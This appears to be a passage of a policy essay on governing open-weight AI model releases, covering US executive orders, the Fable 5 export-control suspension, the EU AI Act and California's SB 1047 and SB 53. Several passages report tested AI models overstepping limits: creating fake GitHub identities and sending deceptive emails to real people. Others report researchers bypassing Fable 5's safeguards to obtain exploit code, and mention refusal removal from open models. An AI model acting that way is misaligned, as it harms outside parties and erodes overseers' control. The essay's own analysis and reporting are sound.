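The Collingridge dilemma is much more severe for open models. The developer of a closed model keeps most of its control while it gathers evidence, so it gives up fairly little by waiting. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control just as the widest use begins and the best evidence starts to arrive.

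Legislation is slower still. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. Suppose it took only two years from the first serious harm done with a new closed model. In mid-2026, open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that lag held, open models would have had the same ability for 17 to 20 months by the time the law took effect. The law could restrict later releases, but it would come too late to stop the release of those models.

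Supporters of both open release and company-led discovery can reasonably reply that open developers can learn from closed models. A closed model usually reaches a dangerous level of ability first. Its developer can watch for misuse while it still controls the model, and an open developer has several months to study the results before publishing something equally capable. This would preserve much of the benefit of learning from use. But it works only if closed developers publish what they find, including embarrassing incidents, and if open developers then hold back or find a fix that still works after the model is published. It also fails for misuse that a closed model's filters prevent, because a lack of harm from the filtered model is little evidence that an unfiltered copy would be safe.

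Zuckerberg proposes protections outside the model itself. He would restrict the physical materials needed for biological and chemical weapons, speed up the approval of new treatments, and use early access to models to secure critical software. These measures do not depend on recalling a released model, and they would also help against stolen and foreign models. But they have to be in place before attackers use the model.

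Where neither reply is enough, a company that wants to publish the most capable open model yet has to rely on its pre-release tests to predict what strangers will do with the model for years, including with tools that don't exist yet. Supporters of company-led discovery think legislators make this kind of prediction badly, but the company has to make it too, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

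## The case for a government decision, and the forms it has taken

A public agency judging the same model would have no sales at stake. People who want the government to decide also point out that the victims of a bad release usually had no part in it. An attacker can shut down a hospital's network with a model the hospital never bought. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal Labs had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Courts can make a developer pay for such damage, but only up to what the developer owns.

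That premise alone supports compulsory insurance about as well as it supports official approval. The case for approval also relies on competition between companies, because a rule that binds all of them would ease the pressure that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories described. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $1 billion if its customers can go to a competitor, but only $100 million if the competitor has to wait too. The company might refuse to delay voluntarily but accept a law that delays everyone. However, competitors in countries without such a law would gain.

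A government can also learn things that a company cannot. It can order several developers to hand over unpublished test results, then compare them. Its intelligence services may know that a gang is preparing to attack hospitals and lacks only one skill, which a new model has. But a developer can't check a decision that officials base on secret evidence, so somebody independent, such as a judge, would have to.

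Supporters' last premise is that people whom voters can remove should make a choice of this size. Publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking changes what every hospital and bank has to defend against, and nobody can reverse it. Many Americans seem unhappy to leave that choice to companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. But people who distrust companies don't necessarily trust officials. And if the reason for involving the government is that voters should have a say, a law passed by elected legislators fits better than an order from one department.

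### Five powers

A government that wants a say over releases can take several different powers, and they differ in what they can stop.

| Power | What the government can do | What it can stop if the model is closed | What it can stop if the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Make the developer publish its safety tests and report accidents | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
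| Voluntary review | Test the model early, if the developer agrees | A release that the developer is willing to delay | A release that the developer is willing to delay |
| Mandatory testing | Require a test of every model above some level of ability | An untested release | An untested release |
| Licence | Refuse permission for a release | Any release that officials judge too dangerous | Any release that officials judge too dangerous |
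| Order to withdraw | End access after release | Further use of the developer's service | New downloads from sites within its reach, but not the use of existing copies |

Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that took over a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts. If the law only requires disclosure, the company has to publish that result, hospitals get some warning, and the weights come out on schedule. In a voluntary review, officials can ask the company to wait, but it can refuse. If the law only requires testing, the company has to finish the test before it publishes the weights, but it can publish them even if the model fails. If the law requires a licence, officials can block the release by refusing one. An order to withdraw the model comes after publication, when the people most likely to misuse it already have a copy.

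These powers overlap in practice. Mandatory testing amounts to licensing if officials can block a model that fails. A voluntary review is hard to refuse if the government can punish refusal by other means, which is roughly what critics think happened in the United States in 2026.

### The order Trump did not sign

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026. Fortune (2026) traces the order to the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability had worried both officials and the company. Accounts differ on whether the draft made review before release mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review. But Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to be voluntary, Fortune also called the vetting voluntary, and Semafor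 reported that the draft would have created some oversight but no official licensing regime. Most of the evidence suggests that companies could have declined the review.

The White House called off the signing hours beforehand. Semafor's sources said that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded it to do so. Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned the president that day, according to Fortune. A source quoted in Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers" wanted the order. Trump's public explanation was that the order could harm American competitiveness. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary vetting.

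The episode weakens the claim that a government makes decisions independently of commercial interests. A few wealthy men could reach the president on the day of the signing, while the hospitals and banks the order was meant to protect could not. But the companies were divided, and the draft's opponents won only a twelve-day delay and a weaker text.

### Voluntary review, from 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) finds that the order kept many features of the May draft. The biggest reported change was to the length of the review, which Mondaq says fell from the 90 days under consideration to 30.

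*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early.

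Those 30 days end on the day a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Many summaries describe them as a period before public release, which may come much later. If the order had been in force when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April, officials could have had the model in March. The government can then use the results to protect its own networks before the approved defenders have the model. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

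The order has two large gaps. Models are assessed under it only for hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. Participation is also voluntary. The last sentence of the section on frontier models rules out reading it to authorise a compulsory licence or other official clearance before a release. That limit applies only to that section, though, and ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power.

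### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to stop any foreign national from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. The order was the first export control on specific AI models instead of chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open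 weights*.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. If that account is complete, the government acted on a private company's findings and not on secret intelligence, although its access to such intelligence is one of the main reasons for involving it.

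Anthropic objected on grounds of marginal risk. When it repeated the work in the Amazon report, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. The company argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it was losing money while its models were offline. But outsiders could easily repeat the comparison, because the other models were available.

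Withdrawing the models also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Three days after the order, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it because it had taken the best models away from defenders. The Next Web also reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the order as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models.

The government relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June it let a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

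Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for the tests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this as an attempt to settle security concerns before they could delay another release. The order therefore brought real changes, even though its technical basis looks weak.

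At about the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). After June, a company deciding whether to join the voluntary review knew that the government could take its models off the market for weeks. For that reason, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the arrangement as licensing in practice, even though the June order disclaims licensing.

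### A private rulebook and a public accord

Officials finished the framework for voluntary review by 1 August and presented it three days later at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. They did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it appears to leave out open-weight models and applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks. A source told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers were to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies would review them.

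During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it, which goes further than most proposals. This would restrict use inside the company, where the trouble at Hugging Face began. But the restriction would come late if the company had already been using earlier versions of the model for months.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from breaking into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among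 the commitments. Trump compared the document to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The Accord is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

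Neither deadline requires a company to hold back a model. An audit of whether a model works as intended also suits closed release better than open release. An auditor could confirm that an open model refuses to attack hospitals, but anyone could still remove the refusal after downloading it.

### The bills

State laws have mostly required disclosure, but legislators might go further. In the summer of 2026, Axios compared two proposed versions of a Massachusetts bill. The version that Anthropic endorsed would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

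A company required to test every six months could still release a model before testing it. If its tests fall in January and July, it could finish an open model in February and publish the weights in March, four months before the next test. By July it would be too late to keep the weights private, though the developer of a closed model could still act on the result. Unless the law also required a test of each new model, Anthropic's preferred version would therefore do much more about closed models than open ones.

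In Congress, the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. Nolan, writing in August, reports that the new bill would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill directly challenges the June order, under which the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

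The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It has not become law. According to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. No test result would make it lawful to release a banned system, whether the release was open or closed. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

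### Amodei's tests and Hassabis's standards body

In his statement of 27 July 2026, published by Anthropic, Amodei called for mandatory tests of hacking ability, biological risk and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. The tests would take place before release and apply to all sufficiently capable models from any country. He cited with approval industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also wanted testing, rather than prior judgement, to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk.

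The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails testing. But in its June objection to the export controls, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mandatory tests combined with that power would amount to a licensing system for the most capable models.

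A rule that sets the same requirements for open and closed models could still block more open models than closed ones. A closed model can pass testing with its filters on, since customers will use it that way. Testers should remove an open model's refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results. Supporters of the rule would call those results accurate, since the open model is easier to misuse, but a company that publishes weights might reasonably call it a rule against open release.

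Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan the same month. Unlike Amodei's, it would not make tests compulsory at first. As Clark recounts it, Hassabis wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would write the tests, work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on those concerning national security, and help define which models count as frontier. Developers of frontier models would "be encouraged" to publish details of their systems, improve their cybersecurity and vet their staff.

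The voluntary stage would last until the tests were shown to work, after which, Hassabis wrote, "formalisation could quickly follow". He did not set a date or say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Before formalisation, a company could ignore the body and publish its weights without breaking any rule. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder with an interest in the comparison, calls his company's proposals "somewhat toothier". But the stockbrokers' authority, on which Hassabis modelled the body, can fine firms and expel them from the business.

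The two plans differ mainly over how much the government should know before it can block a release. Amodei thinks the danger justifies mandatory review now, even with imperfect tests. Hassabis would accept some unreviewed releases while testers learn what works. His approach is easier to defend for closed models, because a developer can still withdraw a dangerous one after release.

### Can officials judge a model well, and in time?

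The June order against Anthropic is the strongest evidence that officials may judge badly. They recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people because it had done something that, according to Anthropic, much weaker models could also do. Supporters of a government role can reply that the procedure was at fault. The government had a technical institute, CAISI, whose researchers later tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed they were extraordinarily strong. A law could require such a test before an order takes effect, except in an emergency.

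Skilled testers also make mistakes. Nolan reports that models under test at the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in July 2026. They created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now building new network controls. But a government that makes dangerous tests compulsory will run more of them, and it needs to be at least as careful as the companies it supervises.

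The speed of testing depends as much on the number of testers as on the length of each test. If one team needs 30 days per model, it can test about twelve a year. If developers submit eighteen, six will be waiting at the end of the year, and the last of them will wait about six months. A second team would remove the queue without shortening any test. A quick test for one danger is possible: British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot opened it to the public, though their test was far from complete.

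A government short of experts may also borrow them from the companies. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power. This speeds up testing but makes officials dependent on a company they may have to overrule. Paying for the tests with a fee on all large developers would reduce that dependence.

### Secret rules and political pressure

A large developer that attended the White House meeting can design its next model to pass the review, while a small one cannot tell whether the review applies to it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that helped lead the appeal and wants stronger federal rules, had earlier written of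 the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to pass by doing badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills worry the agency most. These reasons don't justify keeping the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the way to appeal secret.

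The fear of political control is harder to answer. Privacy Daily's *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, who welcomed the June order's testing programme but warned that it must not become a way to "punish companies for political or other arbitrary reasons". Anthropic's experience shows why someone might fear this. Bove reports that the Department of Defense had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amodei had also reportedly resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

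None of this proves that the June order was a punishment. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. But because the Commerce Department gave no specific reasons in its letter, neither Anthropic nor outsiders could rule out a political motive.

Opponents of licences often treat this as a reason to give the government no power over releases. The June order supports the opposite conclusion, because officials stopped a model without any licensing law. Without such a law, they still have export controls, which were designed for other purposes and have no published standard for AI models. A statute could require written reasons, a short deadline and a right of appeal to a court. It would also give every future administration a tool for delaying models, and an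 administration determined to abuse it might find technical reasons to cite. The value of the safeguards depends on whether courts would check that the stated reasons were the real ones.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. If model weights count as speech, requiring permission to publish them is a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Whether they do matters most for open models, because a licence would control the act of publishing.

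*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects AI in two ways. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, so the government cannot keep a model's answers from them. And when a company chooses training data, sets a model's aims and shapes its guardrails, it makes editorial choices like those the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. An essay on the legal site Lawfare claims that language models are close to "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Laws that restrict them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more than necessary, though the essay accepts that some laws could pass.

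Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that weights differ from source code. Programmers read each other's code and learn from it, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar point about a model's answers. ChatGPT might tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so it is hard to say which human is speaking. The legal scholar Peter Salib concludes that such answers are not protected speech in themselves, but that AI still gets weaker protection as a tool people use to speak and listen, as loudspeakers do.

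These arguments concern different things, so a court could protect a chatbot's answers and still hold that a file of weights is a product. It might also distinguish between publishers. A student who posts a small model so that others can check a finding is communicating something, and has a better claim to protection than a company distributing a free product to attract customers.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They still class official limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so they expect trouble in court even though they favour strong controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants lawyers to look for good test cases on whether making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball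 also asks who outside the AI laboratories would have the right to sue.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wrote on 28 October that the status of weights was still unclear, but that any licence for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Those protections might resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a state board could review films before their release only if it decided quickly, went to court itself to stop a film, and bore the burden of proof there. Under a similar law on model weights, an agency could briefly hold back a dangerous model but would soon have to show its evidence to a judge. In June 2026 the Commerce Department kept two models offline for more than two weeks on the basis of a letter that gave no details.

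## Rules that treat open models more lightly

Legislators can base a rule on what a model can do, how its developer releases it, or both. The review framework that US officials finished in August 2026 reportedly uses both. It grew out of the June executive order, which allows developers to volunteer a frontier model for up to 30 days of government testing before release. People briefed on the framework say it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but exempts open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. Axios' *Scoop* adds that nothing in the framework is meant to restrict open models after their release.

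This arrangement is puzzling because it exempts the models that nobody can withdraw after release. Suppose two companies each finish a model that can take over a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts. One company plans to sell access to its model, which it could later withdraw, and officials may spend a month testing it. The other plans to publish its model's weights, so the framework doesn't cover that model, even though a mistaken release would be permanent.

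### The defence of the exemption

The researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exemption in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls one model and its safeguards, so testers examine the same model that customers will use. But people turn an open model into thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be out of date within days, and would still give users false confidence that the government had approved the model. He would rather test AI systems where they run, with the passwords, tools and network access that let them do damage.

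This is a good argument against treating a passed test as proof that a model is safe, but it does not show that testing an open model is pointless. Testers can remove the model's refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to estimate what modified versions will be able to do. Testing systems where they run would help a hospital that installs an open model, but not against criminals, who will not submit their private copies for testing.

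The summer's break-ins involved closed models, as Oktenli also points out, but they happened during testing. They are therefore evidence about how companies contain their models, and only weak evidence about either kind of release. Until its developer posts the weights, an open model is as secret and as easy to withhold as a closed one, so officials could examine it under the same security arrangements.

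The exemption affects only open models strong enough to need a review, because the framework already leaves out models that are not state-of-the-art. It is therefore hard to defend on the simpler ground that open models are less capable, even though Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that they did not yet match the top American models.

Officials had political reasons too. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition. In the same article, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models, since it relies on companies that want to cooperate. His point explains why the framework cannot reach Moonshot, but it gives no reason to exempt Meta or Amazon, which do cooperate with the government.

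The exemption may not help the companies it spares. Nolan reports that some open developers worry customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They had little chance to ask because, according to Stan, officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August discussions.

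### Talk of an extension

Officials never presented the exemption as permanent. At the meeting on 4 August, they told companies they were considering whether to include open models, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the next day. A week later, WIRED reported that they would almost certainly widen the framework. According to a Chinese account of that report, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once those models matched Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials feared that leaving open models without official approval would discourage American companies from building them. They also admitted privately that a test of up to 30 days could slow development.

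Open models have since reached that level or come close to it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro hacked about as well as Mythos 5, though its Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer for an American review. Among American open models, Amazon's Ergo scored highest on Raschka's general index in early December. A closed model first reached that score in early June, around the time Anthropic released Mythos 5. The index does not measure hacking separately, so Ergo may still fall short of what the official described.

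Nobody outside the process can tell whether the extension has happened. On 13 October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question, and in November the administration was refusing to release any information about it. A company about to publish a powerful model's weights may therefore not know whether the government expects to see the model first.

### The EU's threshold

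The European Union's AI Act also treats open models more lightly, but only up to a certain level of capability. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, images or video.

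Every developer of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of open-source models escape three other duties:

- keeping technical documentation that the authorities can request;
- giving documentation to businesses that build products on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

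To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer may not charge for it. The Commission does not require developers to publish the training code, so a model can qualify and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because large hosting companies must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to it.

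The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety or society. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must meet all the ordinary duties and several more. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

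The cut-off makes sense given the Commission's two reasons for the exemption, which are that open models support research and are already transparent. A business that has the weights can study the model itself, so it has less need for the developer's documents. But publishing the weights does not show whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, so somebody has to test for that before publication.

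#### How 10^25 works

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations in total. Engineers estimate this with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of text would raise the total to 1.26 × 10^25, which is above it.

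A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than one would expect from the figure. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

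Counting operations has a big advantage for open models because a developer can do it before publishing anything. Its weakness is that it measures computing, and companies keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. Distillation, for example, can transfer some of a large model's skill to one that took far less computing to train. Designation is meant to catch such models, but if the Commission designates an open model a month after release, the developer has to evaluate and reduce the risks of a model that other people already have.

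The Act places very few duties on people who alter a model. They become responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and then only for documenting their changes. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing a frontier model's refusals uses far less computing than that. This spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but it leaves the original developer to deal with the risk of alteration before release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary code of practice reflects this. Because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on earlier safeguards and to warn the businesses that will use the model.

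#### After the 2026 changes

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The best-known change postponed many rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, until December 2027 or later. None of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) removes the duties on general-purpose models or alters the open-source exemption. The amendments also did not delay those duties, according to the law firm Cooley.

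The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though once the weights are published, this would stop little more than new downloads from official sites. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Those whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

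One of the amendments suggests an alternative to exempting open models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for this, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be used for it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that if people get around the safeguards, the provider must respond in a way that is reasonable given how it released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. An open developer therefore has to build in safeguards like everyone else, but if someone gets around them, it does not have to take steps that the open release has made impossible.

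### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

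The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but in the final text this applied only to copies they controlled, so a company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies run by other people. The duty to take reasonable care was broader. It covered safeguards against severe harm from the model and its "derivatives", which included exact copies and versions that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer's duty would have extended to practically every version with its refusals removed.

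A strict reading of that duty might have made it too risky to publish a frontier model's weights at all. A more lenient court might have decided that a company took reasonable care if it filtered dangerous material from the training data, ran a worst-case test and found little danger. But companies would have had to publish their weights, which can't be undone, before they knew how a court would read the duty, so many would probably have kept them private. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how risky their actual uses were.

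A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it requires developers to disclose their safety work and does not hold them responsible for every copy. Any developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments with each new model. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The revenue threshold, which Amodei cited in his argument with Sacks, therefore exempts smaller companies from most of the law.

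SB 53 makes no exception for open models. It counts a model as deployed when a developer lets others use, modify or copy it, which includes publishing the weights. Open developers can meet nearly all of its duties, because the plan and the report are due by the day of release. They may struggle to learn of incidents on private machines, but they can report the ones they hear about. Like other disclosure laws, though, SB 53 cannot stop a release, even if the developer's own assessment finds serious risks.

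The law also has a marginal-risk rule, under which a developer need not count the danger from information that people could already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore cannot argue that its model's advice on weapons is harmless because an earlier open model gives the same advice.

SB 53 may not last in its present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws.

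### Three models under the same rules

Suppose a university publishes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. A company with yearly revenue of $80 million publishes one with 60 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Thanks to clever training, it is nearly as good at hacking as the best closed models. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion publishes a frontier model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 100 trillion tokens. All three models have permissive licences and are available free in Europe and California.

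| | University model | Mid-sized model near the frontier | Frontier model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| US framework, as described in August 2026 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| US framework, if officials extend it to open models | Not covered | Covered only if officials judge it state-of-the-art | Covered, if the company agrees to take part |
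| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and summary of training content | The same two duties, unless the Commission designates it | All duties, including evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered | Safety plan, tests, audits and reasonable care over copies |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Published safety plan, report on the model and incident reports |

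The university's duties are light everywhere, as they should be. It may have none in Europe, because the Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research.

The mid-sized model is the hard case because it could help an attacker almost as much as the best closed models, yet none of these rules require its developer to test it for danger unless the Commission intervenes. If the developer added a clause like Moonshot's, making large hosting companies pay, the developer would lose the European exemption. It would then have to write technical documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Neither the clause nor the paperwork would change how dangerous the model is.

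If the frontier developer publishes its weights, it has serious duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but none under the American federal framework. Keeping them private would not change its formal duties under those two laws, but federal officials would then want to test the model for up to a month. The federal framework is therefore the only current set of rules that would let the company avoid a safety check by publishing its weights.

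### Good and bad reasons for lighter rules

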